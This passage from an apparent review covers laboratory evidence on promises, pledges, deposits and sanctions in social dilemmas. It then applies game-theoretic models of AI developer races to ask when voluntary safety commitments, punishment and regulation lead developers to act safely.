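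Enforced contracts, in which the players agreed on exact squares and the system moved the chips automatically, raised the joint score for the average model from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On unequal boards, most of the benefit went to the weaker player, who could not finish without help. That player's score rose by 68 per cent, while the stronger player had no significant gain.

Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted during play, did worse than no contract on boards where each player needed the other. Both players finished 46 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent without a contract and 79 per cent with an exact contract. The two kinds covered about the same number of squares, usually too few, but players with a contract in ordinary language made half as many further offers to help each other, often giving the contract as the reason. An incomplete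 agreement can therefore do harm if the parties treat it as complete.

Better reasoning does not seem to make models cooperate without such arrangements. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested models in a public goods game where they could join an institution that punished free-riders at a cost to its members. Reasoning models cooperated less than others. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models without explicit reasoning also defected.

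The models are also a poor guide to how people would behave. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with people in earlier studies, who cooperated between 20 and 50 per cent of the time in prisoner's dilemmas. Each model either cooperated far more often than that or did not cooperate at all.

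## Do people keep commitments in experiments?

People in experiments keep many promises that they could break without penalty. The theory predicts this badly, because a player who cared only about the payoffs would promise to help in the donation game and then refuse. Other predictions fit the experiments better. Pledges usually work better when something backs them, and people are reluctant to join an agreement if they can benefit from it without joining.

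### Talk without a penalty

*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 measurements of how much communication changes cooperation. On average, letting people communicate raised cooperation by about one standard deviation. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average participant who could communicate would be more cooperative than about 84 per cent of those who could not. The effect was much larger for face-to-face discussion (1.21 standard deviations) than for written messages (0.46). Communication also helped more in larger groups, which would be odd if people ignored non-binding statements.

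The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared talk with punishment in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992). They studied groups that shared a resource, such as a fishery, that members could overuse. Some groups could only talk, either once or repeatedly. Some could only sanction each other, and some talked once and could then sanction each other repeatedly. The researchers were challenging the view that people can make credible commitments only if an outside authority enforces them, because they thought it did not fit what many real fishing and farming communities do.

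Mestelman et al. (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, describe groups harvesting a shared resource, where each member had 10 units of effort to spend in some groups and 25 in others. Without talk, both kinds of group drifted towards the overuse that theory predicts for selfish players. With a non-binding discussion before every round, groups with 10 units each quickly reached nearly 100 per cent of the best possible return, while groups with 25 units each reached about 60 per cent. Talk may have worked less well in the 25-unit groups because someone with more units can take more by breaking the agreement and do more damage to the others.

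Ostrom also worked on a later experiment in which people gathered tokens from a shared field on a computer screen. According to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), talking helped the groups more than penalties did. Participants imposed these penalties on each other, as in the models of costly punishment.

### A promise to one partner

Group discussions mix promises with persuasion, planning and getting to know people. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, isolated the promise with a game for two strangers, A and B. If A stays out, both get $5. If A goes in, B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or cooperate and take $10. Cooperation gives A $12 five times in six and nothing otherwise, an average of $10. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B took the $14 or cooperated and A was unlucky. A selfish B would take the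 $14, so A should stay out.

Participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara earned about $16 each for an hour. In some sessions, B could first write A a message. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which both players got $7 if A stayed out, which made trusting B less attractive to A.

| | A goes in | B cooperates | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for staying out, no messages | 56% | 44% | 20% |
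| $5 for staying out, messages from B | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $7 for staying out, no messages | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 for staying out, messages from B | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Of the 48 B's who promised to cooperate, 38 (79 per cent) did, compared with 33 per cent of the 43 who could have promised but didn't. This gap may be partly because people who already meant to cooperate were more willing to promise. But that alone would not raise the overall rate of cooperation, which across both versions was 57 per cent when B's could write and 34 per cent when they could not.

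A also earned more on average by believing a promise and going in than by staying out. A's average return from going in is $10 times the chance that B cooperates. Without messages, this was about $4.40 in the first version and $2.50 in the second, less than A could get by staying out. After a promise, it was $7.50 and $8.30. When A wrote to B instead, B's were no more likely to cooperate than with no messages, so contact between the players was not enough without a promise from B.

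### Why people keep their word

Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is that people feel guilty about letting others down, and feel worse the more the others expected. Suppose B feels guilt worth 50 cents for every dollar by which A is disappointed. If A is 60 per cent confident that B will cooperate, A expects $6, so B would feel $3 worth of guilt for not cooperating, less than the $4 B would gain. If a promise raises A's confidence to 90 per cent, A expects $9, the guilt rises to $4.50, and B cooperates.

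The experiment supported this account. After the game, Charness and Dufwenberg paid participants for accurate guesses about what the others had expected. In every version, B's who cooperated guessed that A's had expected more cooperation than B's who didn't cooperate guessed. They doubted that people keep promises simply because they dislike lying. They note that nobody feels guilty about bluffing in poker, because nobody expects honesty. On this view, a pledge that everyone already discounts gives its maker little reason to keep it.

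But the choices could have shaped the guesses, rather than the reverse. Someone who plans to cooperate may assume that others expect this. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of a promise from the effect of the expectations it creates. He recruited 192 students in Jena, Germany, who played eight rounds and never met the same person twice. In each round, two students exchanged short messages, and the computer then picked one of them to make B's choice, with euros instead of dollars. In half the pairs, the computer replaced the other student with someone from a different pair before B chose.

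The student making the choice knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier messages. The new partner did not know about the switch, so their expectations stayed the same. If people keep promises to avoid disappointing others, a promise someone else made to the new partner should affect the student's choice as much as a promise the student made.

| Share who cooperated | Original partner | New partner, who had received a promise | New partner, who had received none |
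|---|---|---|---|
| Student had promised | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Student had not promised | 52% | 54% | 56% |

In Vanberg's experiment, students who had promised to cooperate did so far more often with the person they had promised than with a new partner to whom someone else had made the same promise. They believed that both partners expected nearly the same of them. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their own promises, whatever the other person expects. Later experimenters changed what promisors thought their partners expected, and found that this also affected whether they kept their promises. People therefore seem to be motivated both by a wish to keep their word and by what their partner expects, though expectations seem to matter mainly to those who made the promise.

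*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tested whether participants were trying to look good to the experimenters. It repeated the game under a double-blind procedure meant to remove this motive, and got results statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. Whether the partner finds out does seem to matter, since cooperation in a similar game was about 10 per cent higher when the partner was certain to see any betrayal.

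### Prepared promises and announced numbers

Promises affect behaviour much less when people cannot put them in their own words. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let B send either a ready-made promise or no message. Behaviour was much the same as when B had no way to send a message. Either a standard sentence felt less binding to the sender, or the receiver had less reason to believe it, and a sender who expects not to be believed has less reason to feel guilty about breaking a promise.

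*The Role of Non-Binding Pledges in Social Dilemmas with Mitigation* reviews public goods experiments in which players could announce only how much they intended to contribute. These announcements were largely ineffective on average, except when players could also punish those who did not cooperate. In one set of experiments, some groups used the announcements to coordinate and did better than the best silent group, while in other groups false announcements left cooperation below that of the worst silent group. Letting players add an explicit promise to the announced amount raised cooperation, even though the instructions stressed that the promise was not binding.

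Countries use a similar procedure for climate policy, known as pledge and review. Each announces what it intends to do, and the others later assess its record. Disapproval from the others may influence what countries do. But if countries behave like the players in these experiments, their announcements will change little unless the others can also penalize failure.

*Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* reports even less encouraging results. In its experiments, strangers could make public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication did not help players reach the efficient outcome, and some made it less common. Cooperation fell when players could publicly commit to an action, possibly because repeated play already lets players stop cooperating with a partner who doesn't cooperate, and a player who is committed to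 an action gives up that response.

### Binding oneself or binding everyone

Few people may make a pledge that binds only themselves, even if it is fully binding. In *The Effects of Communication and Commitment in a Public-Goods Social Dilemma*, Chen and Komorita (1994) compared several kinds of pledge with no pledge at all. They found that pledges increased cooperation, but how much depended on the level of commitment required. In their view, people can use a pledge to coordinate only if it involves some commitment.

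In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001), pledges and contributions came to 36 per cent of what players had when a pledge bound only the person making it. They reached as much as 73 per cent when a pledge bound everyone in the group to the same amount.

The payoffs in the five-player game explain the direction of this difference. A player who binds only herself to contribute 1 loses 0.4, whatever the others do. If the same pledge makes all five contribute, she gains 2. A player who looked only at the payoffs would therefore pledge nothing in the first case and everything in the second. Real players pledged more than that when they bound only themselves, and less when they bound everyone.

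Climate negotiators face the same design choice. Under pledge and review, a country that raises its own pledge bears the cost alone. If all members of an agreement must adopt the same minimum carbon price, as in Nordhaus's climate club, a country that argues for a higher price is also asking the others to do more. Chen and Komorita imposed such a rule on their players, so their experiment does not show how to get countries to accept one.

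Kurzban and colleagues tested whether people would commit themselves if they could do it a little at a time, as Schelling had suggested for the two donors to the Red Cross. They put 50 students at the University of Arizona into groups of five. In each of ten rounds, every student had 50 tokens and 90 seconds to move them into a group account. Each token in the account paid a third of a token to every member, including the contributor. Contributing a token therefore cost the student two-thirds of a token and left the group as a whole two-thirds of a token better off. Everyone could see all the contributions as they changed.

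In half the groups, players could take back tokens they had put in. Some put in many and removed them in the last few seconds, apparently hoping that others would leave theirs in. Contributions in these groups fell over the ten rounds. In the other groups, players could only add tokens, so each token was a small binding commitment, and contributions stayed fairly steady. But averaged over all rounds, the difference in contributions was not statistically significant.

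Another 100 students played with less information, seeing either only the highest or only the lowest contribution in their group. Contributions rose in just one of the four arrangements, in which players saw the lowest contribution and could not withdraw tokens. These players knew that everyone had committed at least that much, and could not see how much they could gain by exploiting the most generous member. In the groups that succeeded, players stayed about one token above the minimum, which gradually raised it.

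Even this arrangement worked in only three of five groups. By the end, those three were contributing more than 75 per cent of their tokens, and the other two less than 10 per cent. A single player who refuses to add anything keeps the lowest figure at zero, and everyone else can see it. One student in a failed group contributed nothing in seven of the ten rounds and explained that this was the dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others did. With so few groups, the chance presence of one or two such players could have changed the result considerably.

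### Deposits

*Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) proposed a deposit scheme for groups with no common authority. Each player first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If everyone pays, the institution refunds those who then contribute and keeps the other deposits. If anyone declines, it returns all deposits and the group plays the ordinary game. In the five-player game, the deposit, like any other penalty, would have to exceed 0.4.

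The institution that holds the deposits needs little power, because it only has to keep the money of members who don't contribute. It can also leave it to members to prove that they contributed. But Gerber and Wichardt point out that members must be able to afford the deposit and the contribution at the same time. A player who has only 1 cannot deposit 0.4 and still contribute 1. They suggest dividing a large project into stages, so that each returned deposit can secure the next contribution.

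Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested deposits in the laboratory in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*. When an agreement required everyone to join, groups came close to the best possible result. When it required only some of them to join, deposits were far less effective and in some cases disruptive. This fits the theory of stable coalitions, in which each player would rather stay out, but it fits less well with Han and colleagues' simulations, where proposers did best by requiring four signers out of five. Unlike the simulated proposers, people may resent paying for someone who stays out, or hold back in the hope of being that person.

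The theory was less accurate about how large a deposit has to be. Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, found that deposits helped even when they were too small, in theory, to deter cheating. In the five-player game, a deposit of 0.2 would still leave a cheat 0.2 better off than a player who contributed. Cherry and McEvoy think small deposits help people coordinate. Paying one may show the others that a player expects the agreement to work, which matters to people who are willing to contribute if others do too. The deposits still worked when players were uncertain how much they would gain from cooperating.

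### Who joins and who enforces

Experiments on voluntary coalitions support the warning that agreements will be small. When members had to contribute a set amount and outsiders could contribute as much or as little as they liked, few players joined, and the group did little better than it would have with no coalition. Letting the coalition fine its members does not solve this problem, because outsiders escape the fines.

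People do not seem to object to sanctions as such. Gerber and Wichardt cite experiments by Gürerk and colleagues in which participants could choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Participants learned to choose the group with sanctions, where most contributed fully and punished free-riders. Members shared only their own group's public good, so nobody could avoid the rules and still benefit from them. In a coalition experiment, players can stay out of the coalition and still benefit from it, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

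Outsiders may help to enforce an agreement they did not join. In *Paying to Punish on a free ride*, McEvoy let both members and non-members of a coalition pay to punish a member who broke its terms. Non-members were as likely to punish as members, even though they were free-riding themselves. They benefited from the members' contributions, but a purely selfish player would have let someone else pay for the punishment. Models in which second-order free-riding (leaving punishment to others) undermines enforcement may therefore be too pessimistic, at least when punishing is cheap.

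### From students to firms and states

A firm's reasons for breaking a pledge can be much stronger than a student's. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, cooperating cost B $4. Most people who had promised to cooperate did so, which suggests that breaking their word would have felt worse than losing $4. The experiment doesn't show that they would have given up $4,000, and a company may stand to gain millions by breaking a pledge. The groups with 25 units of effort also did worse than those with 10, although they had the same opportunity to talk.

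Larger stakes can also strengthen the reasons to keep a pledge. Charness and Dufwenberg's participants were anonymous and met only once, so someone who broke a promise risked no lost business, lawsuits or angry customers. Firms and governments often risk all of these. The experiment isolates the effect of the promise itself, which is likely to be a small part of what makes a large organization keep its word.

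The effect of a promise may be even smaller once the leaders who made it have left. Vanberg's students did not feel bound by a promise someone else had made. The comparison is imperfect, because a new chief executive speaks for the same company that made the pledge, while the students had no connection with the stranger whose promise they inherited.

In experiments, free conversation and face-to-face meetings increased cooperation the most, while prepared promises and messages containing only numbers did little. A public pledge drafted by lawyers and signed by several companies looks more like a prepared promise. The leaders who negotiated it may have met and given each other their word, but other people also help decide whether their organizations keep it.

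Competition could also make promise-keeping less common. A player B who promised to cooperate and then cheated a trusting player A earned $14, while one who kept the promise earned $10. In a single session, this affects only two people. But if firms copy their most profitable rivals, or if investors move money to those rivals, an initial majority of promise-keepers could shrink, as cooperators do in the evolutionary models.

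Evidence from real treaties gives these doubts some support. Economists who examined the Helsinki and Oslo agreements on sulphur emissions found no evidence that the agreements had reduced them. Governments may have promised mainly what they would have done anyway. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by fixing in advance what counts as a contribution.

The record on joining treaties is more hopeful. Countries do not appear to have avoided environmental treaties that provide for monitoring and enforcement, although Barrett's analysis implied that strict enforcement would give them a reason to stay out. Treaties that offered members assistance attracted more members. However, governments may have accepted the enforcement provisions because they expected nobody to use them, and counting signatures cannot rule that out.

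## Does the argument carry over to a race between AI developers?

The argument carries over to the standard model of an AI race, provided that developers can see who has signed and can punish a signer who cheats. Pledges work there for a slightly different reason than in the agreement game. A developer can only refuse to be the one careful developer in the race, because a rival will go on building AI even without a partner. The model also gives a reason to let developers decline to sign, but that reason weakens once we count harm to the public.

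### The race without pledges

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers racing for a lead so large that the winner takes a prize, B. In each round, a developer acts either safely, which costs c and moves it one step forward, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it s steps, where s is greater than 1. A safe developer needs W rounds to finish and an unsafe one needs W/s. Each round, the two also share a market worth b in proportion to their speeds, and if they finish together they split the prize. A developer that is unsafe throughout has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

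The usual example has b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000, and all payoffs are averages per round:

- Two safe developers each get half the prize over 100 rounds, or 50 a round. Adding 2 from the market and subtracting 1 for safety gives 51.
- Two unsafe developers finish in about 67 rounds, so half the prize is worth 75 a round to each. With 2 from the market, that makes 77, which each keeps with probability 1 − p_r.
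- An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150 a round, and 2.4 from the market, if it avoids a disaster. The safe one gets 1.6 from the market and pays 1 for safety, which leaves 0.6.

At p_r = 0.5, the payoffs are:

| A developer's own payoff | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with 51 for joint safety and 38.5 for joint risk-taking.

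Market income is tiny compared with the prize, so the limits below ignore it. As a share of the prize per round, two safe developers get 1/2 each, two unsafe ones get (1 − p_r)s/2 each, and an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets (1 − p_r)s. Developers therefore do better if both are safe when p_r is above 1 − 1/s. But safety risk-dominates only if 1/2 is more than (1 − p_r)(s + s/2), so p_r must be above 1 − 1/(3s). The dilemma arises when p_r is between these two limits.

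The dilemma zone lies between these limits. In it, both developers would be better off if both acted safely, but unsafe conduct spreads. With s = 1.5, the zone covers risks from 0.33 to 0.78. At lower risks, the developers race and are better off for it, because they finish sooner and disasters are rare. At higher risks, racing is so dangerous that safe conduct spreads on its own.

The dilemma is less severe in the top part of the zone. Once p_r passes about 0.67, even beating a safe rival yields a lower payoff than joint safety. At 0.7, the payoffs are 45.7 and 51 respectively. The race then resembles the stag hunt, in which each side chooses safety only if it expects the other to do so.

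Copying the rival's last move sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but it doesn't work in a short race between AI developers. A developer that starts safe and then copies an unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round. The two then move at the same speed, so the rival keeps its lead and takes the whole prize. Copying works if the finish is a million rounds away, because the prize then adds only 0.01 a round and market income matters more. In such a long race, copying can also deter risks that both developers would be better off taking. The work on pledges covers only short races.

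### Adding a pledge

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which the developers can agree beforehand to act safely in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and it reduces each developer's payoff by ε per round. If one declines, the other races unsafely from the first round. The next table assumes that developers lose ε only when an agreement is concluded.

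| Each developer's payoff | p_r = 0.5 | p_r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sign and act safely | 51 − ε | 51 − ε |
| One is willing to sign, the other openly declines | 38.5 | 61.6 |
| Both openly decline | 38.5 | 61.6 |

At a risk of 0.5, signers' payoffs in the risk-dominance test add up to 89.5 − ε, and those of honest non-signers add up to 77. Pledging therefore spreads if ε is below 12.5, about a quarter of the payoff from joint safety. If signers also lost ε when the rival declined, the limit would be 6.25.

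Without pledges, an unsafe developer could get 76.2 from a safe rival, but an honest non-signer can't, because the signer races too. Both get the same payoff when they meet, so these encounters favour neither strategy. The outcome then depends on whether joint safety, which yields 51 − ε, is better than joint risk-taking, which yields 77(1 − p_r). Apart from the cost of the agreement, signers do better exactly when joint safety is better for the developers. At a risk of 0.2, joint risk-taking yields more, so honest non-signers win.

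Pledging can spread only if signers race when others refuse to pledge, just as proposers in the agreement game had to be free to withhold help. If signers stayed safe whoever they faced, they would get 0.6 against honest non-signers, who would get 76.2.

The threat to race is credible because a signer facing an unsafe rival gets a payoff of 38.5 by racing and 0.6 by staying safe. In the public goods game, by contrast, the contributors would have lost by walking away after one refusal. But racing in response endangers everyone else, because a single refusal then leads two developers to take risks instead of one.

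Signers in this model also race against a developer that acts safely but refuses to sign, and racing in that case is hard to defend as a safety policy. Han and colleagues tried a version in which some signers act safely even without an agreement, and found similar levels of safety.

### Dealing with false signers

With no penalty for cheating, a false signer gets 76.2, less ε, from every honest signer at a risk of 0.5. The pledge then leaves the original dilemma in place. Han and colleagues therefore added punishment and studied a population with five strategies:

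- Punishing signers act safely under an agreement, race without one, and punish a partner who cheats.
- Non-punishing signers behave in the same way but leave the punishing to others, which makes them second-order free-riders.
- False signers accept the agreement and race anyway.
- Honest non-signers decline and race.
- Safe non-signers decline but act safely.

The penalty is a loss of speed instead of a fine. Starting in the round after a breach, the punisher slows the false signer from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5, and gives up some of its own speed to do so. The next table shows the consequences for the two cases that Han and colleagues examined most closely.

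| | Punisher loses 0.3 of its speed | Punisher loses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher's speed after the breach | 0.7 | 0 |
| False signer's speed after the breach | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Who wins the race | Punisher, in about 142 rounds | False signer, in 198 rounds |
| False signer's payoff at p_r = 0.5 | About 1 | About 27 |

Cheating a punishing signer earns less than the 51 from joint safety in both cases. Even so, Han and colleagues found that false signers could appear when punishing greatly slowed the punisher. The payoffs suggest that this happens because signers who would never punish can replace those who would, as in the earlier models of punishment, which leaves the population open to false signers. A new punisher can then drive the false signers out if punishing slows it only a little, because it wins the whole prize whenever it meets one, but it wins nothing if punishing brings it to a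 halt.

In the simulations, honest non-signers prevailed at low risks, and punishing signers prevailed in the lower part of the dilemma zone. Safe non-signers prevailed at higher risks, where the gain from beating a safe rival no longer justifies the danger. Each outcome is the best one for the developers at that level of risk. Developers acted safely more often in the dilemma zone when punishing others reduced the punisher's own payoff less, and the results held for weaker and stronger imitation.

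In another version, an institution such as the European Union or the United Nations punishes false signers, so no developer has to slow itself down. The results were much the same when the institution cut a false signer's speed by 1. A cut of 0.5 worked less well in the dilemma zone. The smaller cut leaves the false signer moving as fast as a safe developer, so it keeps any lead it gained before the penalty.

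### Punishing everyone who takes risks

A regulator could punish all unsafe development without requiring a pledge. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled this in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* by letting safe developers slow down any unsafe rival. They found that punishment reduced unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone but could also lead to what they call over-regulation, by suppressing risk-taking below the zone, where the developers would have been better off racing.

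At a risk of 0.2, two racers get 61.6 each. Suppose a safe developer can cut a racer's speed by 1 while losing only 0.3 of its own. The safe developer then wins the whole prize, for a payoff of about 70 a round, so others copy it. Once every developer plays safe and punishes racers, each gets 51, which is 10.6 less than when they all raced. If developers could openly decline a pledge and escape punishment, they would go on racing and keep the 61.6.

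Punishment can avoid this problem if it completely stops both the punisher and the racer, because a punisher then gains nothing from meeting a racer. Han and colleagues show that, when the prize is large, such punishment favours safety throughout the dilemma zone but not below it. However, every race between a punisher and a racer then stops before either finishes.

Rewards are a gentler alternative. A safe developer could give up some speed to help another safe developer move faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Han and colleagues found several settings in which such rewards sped up development while keeping it safe, and rewards did not cause over-regulation.

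A regulator that wanted to punish only within the dilemma zone would have to know how risky unsafe development is and how much faster it is. If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the developers are better off all racing as long as the risk is below 33 per cent. If it makes them three times as fast, the limit is 67 per cent. Han and colleagues argue that a regulator will rarely know this early on. They cite the double-bind problem, described by David Collingridge in 1980, that people cannot predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to control.

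Their answer is that with a voluntary pledge, nobody has to estimate p_r, because signers will do better than honest non-signers when the risk is high and worse when it is low. But this works through imitation of whichever strategy has done better over many races. Developers in a single race for the most powerful AI would have to choose before seeing any outcomes, and they may know little more about the risk than the regulator does.

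### Harm that developers do not bear

The case for honest risk-taking includes only the developers' own gains and losses. At a risk of 0.2, two racers get a total of 123.2 a round and two safe developers get 102, so racing gains them 21.2. If the race has a 20 per cent chance of causing one disaster that also harms outsiders, racing makes society worse off when that harm exceeds 21.2 ÷ 0.2 = 106 a round. Over the 67 rounds of an unsafe race, this threshold comes to about 7,100, less than the prize of 10,000. If each racer can cause a separate disaster, the threshold falls to 53 a round for each disaster.

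Honest non-signers still win at this level of risk, however great the harm to outsiders, because that harm doesn't reduce their payoff. The freedom not to sign then allows conduct that is bad for society, although it protects innovation when the developers bear all the risk. The finding that punishing every risk-taker is over-regulation can also reverse. Such punishment reduces the two developers' payoff by 21.2 at this risk, but that loss may be small compared with the harm from a disaster. This analysis omits what the public gains from getting the technology sooner, and including it would raise the threshold.

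If each developer had to pay more than 53 for a disaster it caused, safety would become the better choice for developers too. In the dilemma zone, harm to outsiders strengthens the case for a pledge.

In the original paper, Han and colleagues considered disasters that spread only as far as the other developer, destroying some or all of a safe rival's gains as well. This hardly changed the results for short races, because a safe developer that is losing to an unsafe one gains only 0.6 a round, so it has little to lose.

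The risk of disaster would matter more if one racer's disaster ruined both. With a 0.2 risk for each racer, each would keep its gains only if both avoided a disaster, and would expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 77 = 49.3. Joint safety gives each 51, so signers would come out ahead if making the agreement took little from their payoff. Danger can therefore make a pledge attractive to the developers if they share it, but not if it falls only on the public.

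The low-risk case for racing also depends on measuring payoffs per round. At a risk of 0.2, two safe developers get 5,100 each over the whole race, while two racers expect about 4,100 each. Racing looks better per round because it finishes 33 rounds sooner, and the per-round measure assumes that developers could spend the saved time on another equally valuable race. That assumption may fit firms that launch one product after another. For a single race to a decisive lead, total payoffs seem the better measure, and by that measure developers do better if both are safe whenever the risk is above about 1 per cent.

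### More than two developers

The pledge model has only two developers. The original paper, whose model has no pledges, extends the race to larger groups and finds that the lower limit of the dilemma zone stays at 1 − 1/s while the upper limit rises. With s = 1.5, the zone runs from 0.33 to 0.78 for two developers and from 0.33 to 0.94 for five. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins.

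Their formulas also show what a five-way pledge would be up against. At a risk of 0.5:

| | A safe developer gets | An unsafe developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| All five are safe | 19.8 | – |
| Four are safe and one races | −0.3 | 75.5 |
| All five race | – | 15.4 |

In the public goods game, four contributors still gained 1.4 each when the fifth stayed out. In the race, if the fifth developer races, it wins the prize and the four safe developers get nothing of value. A rule that lets the pledge go ahead with four of five signers therefore fails in the race.

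An all-or-nothing pledge, which takes effect only if all five developers sign, can work. If one declines and all five race, the one that declined gets a payoff of 15.4 instead of 19.8. It therefore has reason to sign as long as the agreement costs less than 4.4. The other four would want to carry out their threat to race, just as a single signer would in the two-player race. But if each developer had a 10 per cent chance of refusing for some reason of its own, all five would sign only 59 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, all five would race.

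Han and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for larger groups but leave pledges among many developers to future work. Agreements in pairs, as in their model, would not be enough, because a developer that had promised one rival that it would be safe would still lose to a third developer that had promised nothing.

### Catching and slowing a cheat

Punishment in the model starts in the round after a breach, so cheats cannot get far ahead before others notice. Suppose instead that an institution cuts a false signer's speed by 1, but only once it discovers the breach. In a race of 100 rounds, the false signer still wins if it goes undetected for more than 50 rounds. Even a certain penalty may therefore fail if it comes too late, and the deterrence condition for a single breach does not account for this delay.

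Detecting unsafe developers achieves little on its own. In the original race model, observers might catch an unsafe developer in any round, but the developer then lost only that round's market income, which was trivial compared with the prize.

The penalty is also large, cutting a developer's speed by two-thirds, from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5. Developers could try to slow a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to work with it, but it is doubtful that either would slow a well-funded company that much. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could also slow a rival for selfish reasons, for instance with a cyberattack, but they model only safe developers responding to unsafe ones.

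An institution could be both stronger and more impartial. Han and colleagues distinguish their pledges from "soft law", meaning codes of conduct and similar standards that no government directly enforces, because signers agree in advance to be penalized for cheating. They suggest that ordinary contracts could enforce these pledges, while the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI developers to promise to share extraordinary profits with society, would need substantial new legal arrangements. But they also say that a global race probably needs an international institution, and creating one would be a large task too.

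They also note that a vaccine developer cannot collect the prize until the authorities approve its product, whereas an AI developer can usually deploy straight away. If AI developers had to show before release that they had followed safety procedures, a developer that won by skipping them might be unable to collect the prize.

### What later models change

In the basic model, any developer may meet any other, and all have equal influence. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2020) places developers on networks instead. Han reports that individual and collective interests conflicted considerably less when a few developers had far more connections than the rest, and that this reduces the need for regulation. Nobody had yet studied how pledges would work on such networks.

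Another simplification is that the winner takes everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes existing models for concentrating on this case, when several AI systems may succeed side by side. At a risk of 0.5, an unsafe developer that beat a safe rival would need at least 66 per cent of the prize to do better than under joint safety. If customers divided their business more evenly than that, racing would be the better choice only against a rival that was also racing. The review also raises the question of how users' trust, public scandals and different regulators would change developers' incentives.

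In two models from late 2026, a disaster at one lab ruins all of them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Three competing labs pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the labs jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent. Gan took the figures for the racing labs from an existing scenario, so they illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate the real danger.

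The labs race even though they share the danger, because each bears only part of the risk it adds but gains a better chance at the prize. A racing lab will accept another month's delay only if that cuts the risk by 33 times as much as a common rule would require. The chance of catastrophe rises with the number of labs, from 53 per cent with two to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five.

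Gan concludes that labs would break a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace, since each would gain by speeding up again. This is consistent with the result for pledges with penalties, because labs in Gan's model choose one pace for the whole period, and nobody punishes them or responds if they break the pledge. If only one lab slows down, the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule.

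The model also separates safety work from speed, which the earlier race model combines in a single choice. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs raised the share they devote to capabilities from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe fell only to 54 per cent. A pledge to do more safety work may therefore lose part of its effect unless it also covers speed. Gan's model also omits harm to outsiders from the labs' payoffs.

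**Restraint without a pledge.** Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic that firms might hold back without an agreement. In their model, two firms can change their speed at any time and can see each other's progress. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can hold back without any agreement, and racing at full speed throughout is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both racing and restraint are equilibria. A pledge might be most useful in this middle range, even with no penalty for breaking it, because each firm would be willing to hold back if it expected the other to.

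In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Signers who rely on noticing a breach in time would face the same problem.

### How people and language models play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a short version of the race in pairs, without pledges. The game lasted nine rounds on average and had the same market payoffs as the example above. The maximum risk of losing everything was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, and only players who won or tied faced it.

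Players often chose to be unsafe, and did so about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Their general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict their choices either. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that players were more likely to be unsafe after their rival had been. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks.

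This fits the assumption that developers will answer racing with racing better than the idea that they will choose between signing and racing according to the risk. These players knew the maximum risk and still responded more to what their rival did than to the difference between 60 and 90 per cent. The tendency to copy an unsafe rival could also make a pledge fragile, because one breach, or a mistaken belief in one, might set off a race.

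Language models are no better a guide to what companies would do. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with seven models and two to five players. Models that acted unsafely about equally often could respond quite differently to their rivals, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs.

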